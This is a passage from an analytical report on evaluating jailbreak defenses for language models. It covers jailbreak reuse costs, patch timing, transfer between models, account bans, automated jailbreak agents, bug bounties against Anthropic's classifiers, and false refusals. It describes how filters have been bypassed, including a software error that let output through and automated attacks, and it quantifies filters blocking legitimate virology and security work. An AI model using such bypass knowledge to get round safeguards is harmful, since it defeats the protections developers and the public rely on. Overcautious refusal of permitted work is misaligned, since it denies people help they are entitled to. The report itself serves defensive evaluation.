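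Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and "ease of weaponization" measures the work that remains once the attacker has it. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, no matter how long the first person worked on it. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0. The same jailbreak can therefore become more severe as soon as someone publishes it.

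### Sharing the cost of 40 hours of work

If 1,000 people use the expert's jailbreak, and each needs five minutes to do so, the average cost is:

average cost per user = finding time / number of users + time to reuse

2,400 minutes / 1,000 + 5 minutes = 7.4 minutes

Without sharing, each person would have needed 40 hours and five minutes, which is 325 times the average of 7.4 minutes with sharing. Unless the finder charges for the jailbreak, even that average is too high for most of them, because everyone except the finder spends only five minutes.

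Once the developer patches the jailbreak, the next person has to spend the full 40 hours or wait for someone else to share a replacement. How much the patch achieves depends on how many people have used the jailbreak by then. Suppose ten new people a day want one, until there have been 1,000, and each replacement takes another 40 hours to find:

| Time until each patch | Users per jailbreak | Average cost per user | Expert hours to supply all 1,000 users |
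|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1,000 | 7.4 minutes | 40 |
| 10 days | 100 | 29 minutes | 400 |
| 1 day | 10 | 4 hours 5 minutes | 4,000 |

Daily patches would make the average effort 33 times as high as a single patch after 100 days would, if each replacement jailbreak were as hard to find as the original. But replacements may be much easier to find. If the expert could get around each daily patch with an hour of changes, supplying everyone would take 40 + 99 = 139 hours, and the average effort would be about 13 minutes. A developer therefore needs to know how long it takes to find the second jailbreak as well as the first.

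### How fast developers patch

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer uses newly discovered jailbreaks to update its model and filters every 24 hours. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. The 24-hour schedule is an assumption, and developers publish little about how long their patches take.

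Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a leading model's safety training can be months behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining is slow and expensive, whereas a developer can update a separate filter much more often. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They sampled many of the jailbreaks from a public website according to how many votes each had on a given day, to imitate how they spread.

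A filter trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained a filter every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining worked because shared jailbreaks changed slowly, and the researchers warn that it fails against completely new ones. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or adapt to it.

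Real patches in 2023 were less thorough. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreak prompts from online communities on successive versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the first two versions. On the third, about 71% of them worked less than 10% of the time. That version refused even to add 1 + 1 when the question came with one of these prompts, so OpenAI had probably blocked the prompts themselves. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

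Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Because nobody could use the model during those 18 days, they don't show how long a jailbreak survives on a product in normal use.

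A patch for one jailbreak may also do little to delay the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the UK AI Security Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved its safeguards. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and get instant feedback on what the filters flagged, so a real attacker would probably need longer.

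Someone also has to check that a patch works in the released product. The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

### How well jailbreaks transfer between models

A jailbreak is more useful to attackers if it also works on other models or on the next version of the same one. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, describes how the bug bounty company 0din reruns its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new model. The catalog had 130 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 that worked on Fable 5.

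The true figure for Fable 5 may be higher, because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0din had finished testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog, so we can't calculate a success rate or tell whether the 91 were all among the 130. The 11 may also have been narrow, since Anthropic wrote two weeks later that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Still, the counts suggest that most old jailbreaks stop working when a developer invests heavily in new safeguards, but a few still work. OpenAI also tests for old jailbreaks that still work, and for GPT-6 Astra it retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

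Jailbreaks transfer better between models that are more similar. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent each resulting prompt to 20 open-weight models ten times. They rated two models as similar if harmless prompts that were close together in one model's representations were also close together in the other's. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another, and strength on the first model was never a poor predictor of transfer when the two models were very similar. When they trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers, jailbreaks transferred better between the two, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

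Their main measure is how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on the other, so it doesn't show what share of jailbreaks transfer. That share can be low, as it was in the test by Bayoumi and colleagues. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreaks hidden in images transferred only to models very similar to the ones they were made for.

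An attacker can also share the method for finding jailbreaks instead of a finished prompt. The method may still work on a different model or after a patch, even if its prompts don't, because the next attacker can run it again to find new ones.

### Whether bans and rate limits restrict reuse

The clearest evidence on bans comes from an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used it to get past the biological misuse filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One run cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries on Anthropic's filters, and about $210 and 800,000 queries on OpenAI's. The filters flagged many of these queries. OpenAI had exempted the testers' accounts from bans, and Davies and colleagues expect it would probably have banned ordinary accounts.

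Account bans could make such a search very difficult. If the filters flagged one query in ten and the company closed each account after ten flags, 660,000 queries would use up 6,600 accounts. But the finished jailbreak also worked on questions that weren't part of the search, so someone who copied it would need only a few queries, and none of them would be flagged if it got past the filters every time.

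Developers can still catch people who reuse jailbreaks by looking at more than one message at a time. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring queries in batches, and a thousand people sending nearly the same text should be easier to notice than one. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and may restrict or ban them. It doesn't report how many people it catches reusing jailbreaks, or how soon.

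Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure the effect of bans. The main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells its members each time they would have lost one. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the first team's total. The same method would work for reuse. Suppose people lose their account after every 20 uses of the shared jailbreak and need two hours to replace it:

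cost per use = 5 minutes + 120 minutes / 20 = 11 minutes

If they lost it after every two uses, the time required would be 65 minutes. Strict bans could therefore make each reuse time-consuming even if the prompt is free, much as a fingerprint attacker has to make a new fake for each victim. However, the evidence so far is about finding jailbreaks. Bans don't help at all with open-weight models, and developers can't force people to install a patch.

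### AI systems that find jailbreaks themselves

If AI systems can find jailbreaks with little effort, the 40 hours may shrink even if nobody shares anything. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in conversation, then left them to plan and carry out the attacks alone. The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14% across 70 harmful requests.

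That figure means that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, largely because it tended to reveal its plan to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the highest harm score to 90% of the requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so for two of the 70 (2.86%).

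When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, each target gave such an answer to at most about 4% of them. Part of the difference may come from repetition, because the attackers had up to ten turns per conversation. Other language models judged the answers, and the targets are now more than a year old.

Small models can jailbreak much larger ones. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers have trained models with only a billion parameters to do this.

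*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may already be more skilled, so the gap doesn't show how much automation would help a novice. The paper also cites a benchmark of 70 challenges in attacking AI systems, of which the best models solved up to 61% without help.

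The automated attack by Davies and colleagues still depended on human work. In about 3,700 hours of attacks on an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, people had found only one fully universal jailbreak. The automated attack needed no person to find a prompt that got past the filters, but Davies and colleagues had spent months developing it. They also used a simple human-found jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. They withheld some details of the attack to make it harder to copy.

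Experts still seem to have an advantage against the strongest defenses. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. With the best one, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round of their testing. The two tests weren't designed to be compared, but they suggest that even a very large automated search can miss jailbreaks that skilled people find in hours.

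### What is left of the expertise factor

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that their jailbreak method requires no technical expertise. If a layman can direct an automated jailbreak system, a tester should rate the attacker as a layman, even if experts built the system. The experts' work counts under equipment while the system is hard to get. Once anyone can download it, it is standard equipment, and neither expertise nor equipment adds points.

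So far, automation has probably made jailbreaking easy for unskilled people only against weaker defenses. A layman using DeepSeek-R1 could have gotten harmful answers from DeepSeek-V3, but would have had little success with Claude 4 Sonnet. Specialists took months to develop the automated attack on Anthropic's filters. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed those filters mainly to stop less skilled people, who might struggle to build such an attack themselves.

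A system that finds jailbreaks doesn't necessarily replace expertise in the harmful subject. It may not help a layman notice a dangerous mistake in an answer about chemistry, for example, although another model might. Testers could check whether expertise still matters by giving laymen and experts the same system, the best available, and comparing their results. If the two groups did equally well, the expertise factor would no longer be useful for distinguishing between attackers.

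### Measurements that would settle the question

Software security researchers already record how long known weaknesses remain usable. *Aftershock* (2026) tracks how long fixes for flaws in Linux, on which Android is built, take to reach Android products. These are the shares still unpatched after the original fix:

| Product | Cases | Median delay | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
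|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Android's core software | 201 | 21.5 days | 39.3% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Pixel phones | 8 | 181 days | 100% | 87.5% | 50% |

A similar table for jailbreaks would show what share still work a day, a week and a month after publication. A company like 0din could produce it by rerunning its catalog regularly instead of only when a new model comes out. Testers should also try close variants, since a patch may stop only the exact wording. To avoid helping attackers, they could publish the counts without saying which jailbreaks still work.

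Testers should also measure the effort of finding a jailbreak separately from the effort of reusing it. After an expert team finds a jailbreak, they could give it to people with no jailbreaking experience, who would use ordinary accounts that can be banned. The effort of reuse is the time these people need to get answers to a fixed set of requests, including any time spent replacing banned accounts.

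Finally, a new team of similar skill should attack the same defense every few months, with access to everything published by then. The team should change each time because a returning team would get faster just by remembering its earlier attacks. If new teams still needed less time each round, public knowledge or better tools would be weakening the defense faster than the developer could patch it.

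If published jailbreaks usually stopped working within a day and bans made reuse expensive, the 40 hours needed to find a jailbreak would be a good indication of how well the defense works. If published jailbreaks kept working for months, most attackers would need only the five minutes it takes to reuse one.

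## What it shows when testers find no jailbreak

Testers can measure the effort of finding and reusing a jailbreak only if they find one. They sometimes find none in the strongest models. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 candidates. People who favor a shared set of attacks can use such a result to calculate an upper limit on the success rate, but advocates of adaptive tests reply that the limit covers only the kind of attack the testers tried, and that the next attacker will try something else.

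### The rule of three

Suppose testers make N independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^N. For small p, that is close to e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. Therefore:

95% upper bound on the success rate ≈ 3 / N

After 1,000 failed attempts, the upper bound on the jailbreak success rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance that all 1,000 attempts would fail.

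The FIDO Alliance uses this rule for false accepts, where a product mistakes one person for another, but with an 80% bound of 1.61/N. A laboratory that tests 245 people can compare 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. If the product confuses none of them, the bound is 1.61 / 29,890 = 0.0054%, well below FIDO's limit of 0.01%. The 95% bound would be almost exactly 0.01%. The 80% bound is easier to meet because a product whose true rate is at the bound has a one in five chance of producing no false accepts in the test, compared with one in twenty for the 95% bound.

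FIDO doesn't apply the rule to fake fingers and faces. The bound covers only the population the sample came from, and laboratories can't collect a representative sample of fakes.

Jailbreak testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. If the invented company's 20 templates had all failed on all 100 goals, 3 / 2,000 = 0.15% would be a rough upper limit on the success rate of more attempts with the same templates on similar goals. But for predicting whether the next template will work, the company has only 20 trials, and the upper limit is about 14%. Even that limit assumes the next attacker picks a template at random from the same collection.

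Many jailbreaks can also remain undiscovered when the bound is low. FAR.AI's test of 1,000 random candidates gives a bound of 0.3% for Claude Fable 5, but the candidates' building blocks have more than 100 million valid combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's bug bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of a clean result and what happened afterward. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output filters that Anthropic trains on examples written by a language model. The model works from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

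Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They had two months and could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the program, they could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

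None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000 hours". They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reports, so it may be too high.

Testers found no universal jailbreak, but in nine reports they got answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had reworded questions to make them harmless or elicited very long answers that picked up points. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some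 of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The output filter had flagged the answers, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the filters, but it would be just as useful to an attacker.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic built a more practical version. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the new version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Without the filters, Claude blocked 14% of them.

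In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every question, and another had a borderline case because it needed parts of an answer as input. Anthropic could truthfully say that its filters blocked over 95% of jailbreaks, even though someone found a universal one that same month.

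Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could normally investigate people who repeatedly trigger them.

### The filters' successors

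Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report bounty results for four later systems. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and universal if it answers all eight:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
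| Last generation: separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange filter, which reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter, which sends suspicious cases to a stronger filter | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production version, which also monitors the model's activations | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

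Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, which refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Whether they found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. The one high-risk attack got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, enough to meet the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues set for a universal jailbreak.

The production version's clean result is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because testers made fewer attempts on that version. At the last generation's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, testers would find 1.1 in 198,000 attempts on average, and none about 32% of the time. They would find no more than one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time. The counts alone don't rule out luck, though the production version may well be stronger, especially since Anthropic had raised the rewards and given testers sample questions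 with the grading criteria.

The two-stage filter is a more direct example of how a clean result can mislead. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, which puts the 95% upper bound on their success rate at about one in 190,000. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound could still be correct for bounty participants, but it didn't apply to these experts.

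### Three thousand hours without a break

If breaks came at a constant rate, the rule of three would work for hours as well as attempts. Finding no break in 3,000 hours would mean, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one break per 1,000 hours. The estimate of 4,720 hours gives a limit of one per 1,570 hours. Ten people working full time would spend that many hours in about four weeks, so even on this generous assumption, the bounty didn't show that the prototype could resist a determined group for long.

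At that limit, we would expect 2.4 breaks in the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration. The two versions of the filters could therefore have been equally strong, even though testers found one universal jailbreak in the demonstration and none in the bounty.

But breaks don't come at a constant rate, because attackers learn. The four people who passed all eight questions in Anthropic's seven-day demonstration all finished in the last two days, so the first five days were a poor guide to the rest. If they had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of all four finishing that late would have been (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. They had to work through the questions first, and Anthropic didn't announce cash prizes until the third day.

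For the same reason, many people testing briefly can't replace one person testing for 100 hours. The bounty's 4,720 hours come to about 26 per active participant. The only universal jailbreak for the exchange filter took 100 hours, and most participants probably stopped long before they could have finished a similar attack.

Testers also differ in skill. Suppose only three of the 183 participants could ever find a universal jailbreak, and each would need 100 hours on average. If they worked 26 hours each, the chance that none of them succeeded would be:

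e^(−78/100) = 0.46

The bounty would end with no jailbreak found almost half the time, even though any one of these experts could break the defense in about two and a half weeks of full-time work. The other 180 people would add more than 4,600 hours to the total without making the test any harder to pass. By the rule of three, 78 hours of skilled work with no jailbreak found rule out only rates above one jailbreak per 26 hours.

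A report of "no break in 3,000 hours" should also include how many people tested, how long the most persistent testers spent, and what those testers had broken before.

### Fixing the attacker or fixing the time

A bug bounty doesn't control who takes part or how long they try, whereas security evaluators control at least one of these. In Common Criteria, the AVA_VAN level sets how capable an attacker evaluators assume, and they estimate the effort needed for attacks that would take too long to finish.

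The other approach is to fix the time. CEN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), known as EN 17640, is a European standard for organizations that set up certification schemes. An organization using it first assesses the risks in its field and decides how capable an attacker to assume at each assurance level. It then chooses the evaluation tasks and sets limits for them, such as the number of days. It also specifies the skills evaluators need for each task, because an expert can do more in a week than a novice can.

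Fixed-time tests cost a predictable amount, and their results are easier to compare. If a report states that two experienced red-teamers who knew how the filters worked found no universal jailbreak in ten days, someone could repeat that test on another model. But a longer test might still have found one. The universal jailbreak for the exchange filter took 100 hours of work, so one person working ten eight-hour days would have stopped 20 hours too early.

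CEN notes in EN 17640 that a fixed-time evaluation probably can't cover attackers with Moderate or High attack potential, because evaluators would need detailed documentation to match them. A developer worried about well-resourced groups would need a longer test with more inside information, or an AVA_VAN-style estimate. The estimate provides more information about strong attackers but depends more on the evaluators' judgment.

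### Who does the testing

When testers report no jailbreak, readers have to trust that they were capable and tried hard, which isn't necessary when the testers can show a working one. Anthropic organized and paid for its own bounties, and everyone who wrote the 2026 paper works there. It published the jailbreak found in the demonstration and the experts' success against the two-stage filter, but a company with less to gain from openness could have left both out.

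In biometrics, FIDO accredits the laboratories and sets the procedure. AI companies have recently begun to invite outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced pilots with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The arrangements differ in several ways:

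| | FIDO laboratory | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the testers | FIDO | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they test | A finished product, by FIDO's procedure | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Topics agreed with each organization |
| Access | The product, set up for testing | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | On site, within the agreed scope |
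| Publication | The laboratory reports only to the vendor and FIDO | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require some redactions | The assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The access in these arrangements would be useful for testing jailbreak defenses, though neither company has presented them mainly as jailbreak tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

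Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. An outsider who attacks one product can't see whether they do. The 128-token error was a flaw in such controls, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs like it can turn into effective jailbreaks however good the filters are. Someone with access to the code might find such a bug without a jailbreak.

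Evaluators with more access usually see more that the company wants to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research likewise obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. If evaluators couldn't disclose such limits, readers wouldn't know whether an evaluator had found nothing or hadn't been allowed to look.

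Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and suggests that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but the criteria don't settle whether friendships are acceptable.

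The main complaint about OpenAI's pilot is about access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four organizations credible and the investigations valuable, but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

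An accredited laboratory is more independent but sees less of the company. For a jailbreak defense, a body like FIDO could choose the testers and set the minimum testing effort, and the company could give them the kind of access METR has. Expertise would still matter. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

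### Measuring how often testers miss a weakness

The most direct way to learn how much it means when testers find no jailbreak is to give them a defense with known weaknesses and count how many they find. Anthropic's bounties did this twice by accident, which is far too few cases to estimate a detection rate. Participants found the software error in the prototype, but they missed the universal jailbreaks that experts later proved were possible against the two-stage filter.

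A developer could run the experiment deliberately by making 20 private copies of its defense and weakening each in a different way, for example by leaving one type of attack out of a filter's training data. Testers would attack these copies and several unaltered ones without knowing which were which. The forbidden topic could be harmless, so that a successful attack produced nothing dangerous.

The detection rate changes how much a clean result should reassure the developer:

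chance of a weakness after a clean test = (prior chance × miss rate) / (prior chance × miss rate + 1 − prior chance)

Suppose the developer initially sees a 50% chance that the real defense has a serious weakness, and testers then report "no jailbreak found". If the testers found 18 of the 20 planted weaknesses, their miss rate is 10%, and the report lowers that chance to 9%. If they found only six, their miss rate is 70%, and the same report lowers it only to 41%.

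The rule of three applies to this experiment too. A team that found all 20 weaknesses could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the developer can plant only the kinds it has thought of. Testing on old versions of a defense with known jailbreaks would be more realistic, as long as the testers hadn't seen those jailbreaks. Anthropic could, for instance, give the two-stage filter to a new team and measure how long the team takes to find what the bounty participants missed.

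## What a report on a jailbreak defense should contain

The four positions on what to report are compatible, and developers can cover all of them in one table.

The format below is a proposal with twelve fields, and all but one have a precedent in spoofing tests or Common Criteria:

| Field | Why readers need it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact product, version, settings and safeguards | The same model can come with different filters | Spoofing laboratories report the product's settings and configuration files |
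| 2. Harm domain, goals and definition of success | Filters that are strong in biology may be weak in cyber | A Common Criteria certificate covers specific security properties |
| 3. Successes and attempts for each attack family, worst first, with intervals | An average can hide an attack that always works | ISO treats the highest rate for any species as the main indicator |
| 4. Success at several attempt budgets | Small chances add up over repeated tries | In spoofing tests, a fake that gets in on any permitted try counts as an error |
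| 5. Grade of adaptivity | Static attacks miss weaknesses that adaptive ones find | Laboratories tailor four of the 14 required species to the product |
| 6. Testers' number, skill, hours and spending | A clean result means little if nobody skilled tried for long | Laboratories report each tester's experience with spoofing |
| 7. Factor profile of the cheapest successful attack, for finding and for reuse | It shows which attackers could break the defense | Smartcard evaluators score identification and exploitation separately |
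| 8. Judge error | Wrong verdicts can account for much of a low success rate | None, because a biometric product itself shows whether it accepted a fake |
| 9. False refusal rate | A chatbot that refuses everything blocks every jailbreak | iBeta caps the share of genuine users that a product may reject |
| 10. Attacks not tested | Readers may assume that the test covered everything | The rules for spoofing tests exclude injection attacks |
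| 11. Who tested, and who chose and paid them | A company can pick weak testers or hide bad results | An accredited laboratory tests, and a separate body certifies |
| 12. Test date and conditions for a retest | Products and attacks both change | iBeta's letters give the software version and test dates |

The first field matters because one model can be sold as two products, and a jailbreak rate for "the model" wouldn't show which one it applied to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to anyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

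Settings can also affect the success rate, so a report should include the reasoning level, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filter versions, and whether account bans were active. Timm and colleagues note, for example, that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

Testers should define success before they start. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. A definition published in advance, such as "detailed and relevant answers to at least 75% of these requests", would have let outsiders check who was right.

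### Results for each attack family

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, provide a good example of why the third field should list attack families separately. They tested five defenses against 13 attack methods on two small models and calculated how much each defense reduced the success rate of each method:

reduction = (rate without the defense − rate with it) / rate without the defense

These are the averages over the 13 methods, and the results for the method that each defense handled worst:

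| Defense | Llama 3 (8B), average reduction | Llama 3 (8B), worst method | Mistral (7B), average reduction | Mistral (7B), worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard, which checks activations | 92% | 46% | 88% | 20% |
| Self-reminder | 91% | 62% | 31% | 0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 77% | 24% | 71% | 23% |
| Llama Guard, a filter model | 58% | 0% | 69% | 21% |

On Llama 3, Hidden State Guard has the best average, but the self-reminder does better when each defense is judged by the attack method it handles worst. A vendor could advertise Hidden State Guard as "stops 92% of jailbreaks" even though, for one method, more than half of the attacks that succeed without the defense would still succeed with it. The self-reminder did far worse on Mistral than on Llama 3, so a defense's result applies only to the model it was tested on.

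Testers should report the numbers of successful and attempted attacks, both with and without the defense. A percentage reduction alone is not enough, because a drop in success rate from 80% to 40% and a drop from 2% to 1% are both 50% reductions. The results without the defense also show how effective the attacks were.

An outside test of two Anthropic models shows why separate results are useful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes the test, which used four families of automated attacks on 7,826 harmful goals. According to the summary in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the models stopped nearly all static attacks that merely disguised the request, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. A developer who saw only the overall rate might have spent months improving defenses against disguised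 requests.

Listing the worst family first creates a statistical problem, because the worst result is partly bad luck. Suppose a defense has a true failure rate of 5% against each of 20 families, and testers try each family once on each of 100 goals. At least one family will get nine or more successful attacks about 73% of the time, although none is worse than the others. Testers can correct for this by running the worst family again on new goals and reporting the second result. Timm and colleagues similarly used new goals to test the candidates that passed their first stage.

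Confidence intervals help too. For 12 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% interval is about 7% to 20%, so readers shouldn't make much of the difference from another family with 9 successes. The interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes by the judge or the possibility that the testers chose weak attacks.

The eighth field should give both kinds of judge error, false alarms and missed jailbreaks, because testers often correct only one. In the test of the two Anthropic models, a panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success by majority vote. This removes false alarms but can't find jailbreaks that the first judge missed. The people who checked Timm and colleagues' scorers looked for both kinds of error. They reviewed all 84 responses on which the scorers and the human labels disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and changed the human label on 18. This lowered the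 share of successful jailbreaks that the scorers appeared to miss from 28.5% to 23.6%.

### False refusals

In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It wanted to reduce false refusals, but kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. A report that covered only how well the old filters stopped jailbreaks would have omitted the false refusals that led Anthropic to change them.

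Even a low false refusal rate can mean that most of the people a filter blocks did nothing wrong. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. For every million requests:

harmful requests blocked = 100 × 0.95 = 95

legitimate requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.005 = 5,000

The filter blocks about 53 legitimate requests for each harmful one. That may be worth it to prevent a chemical attack but not a rude poem, so readers need to know how often the filter blocks both harmful and legitimate requests.

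An average over all users can hide a high false refusal rate among specialists. If one request in 1,000 is about legitimate virology and the filter blocks 40% of those, the blocked virology requests make up only 0.04% of all requests. A developer could accurately report a low overall rate even if the filter made the chatbot much less useful to virologists. Testers should therefore also measure false refusals on legitimate requests from the same field as the harmful goals.

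They also have to say what they count as legitimate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign. It intends to block high-risk dual-use requests, such as help with penetration testing, even though security professionals routinely do that work. It also blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin", which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If Fable 5 refused to help a penetration tester, the tester would call that a false refusal, but under Anthropic's policy the filter worked correctly.

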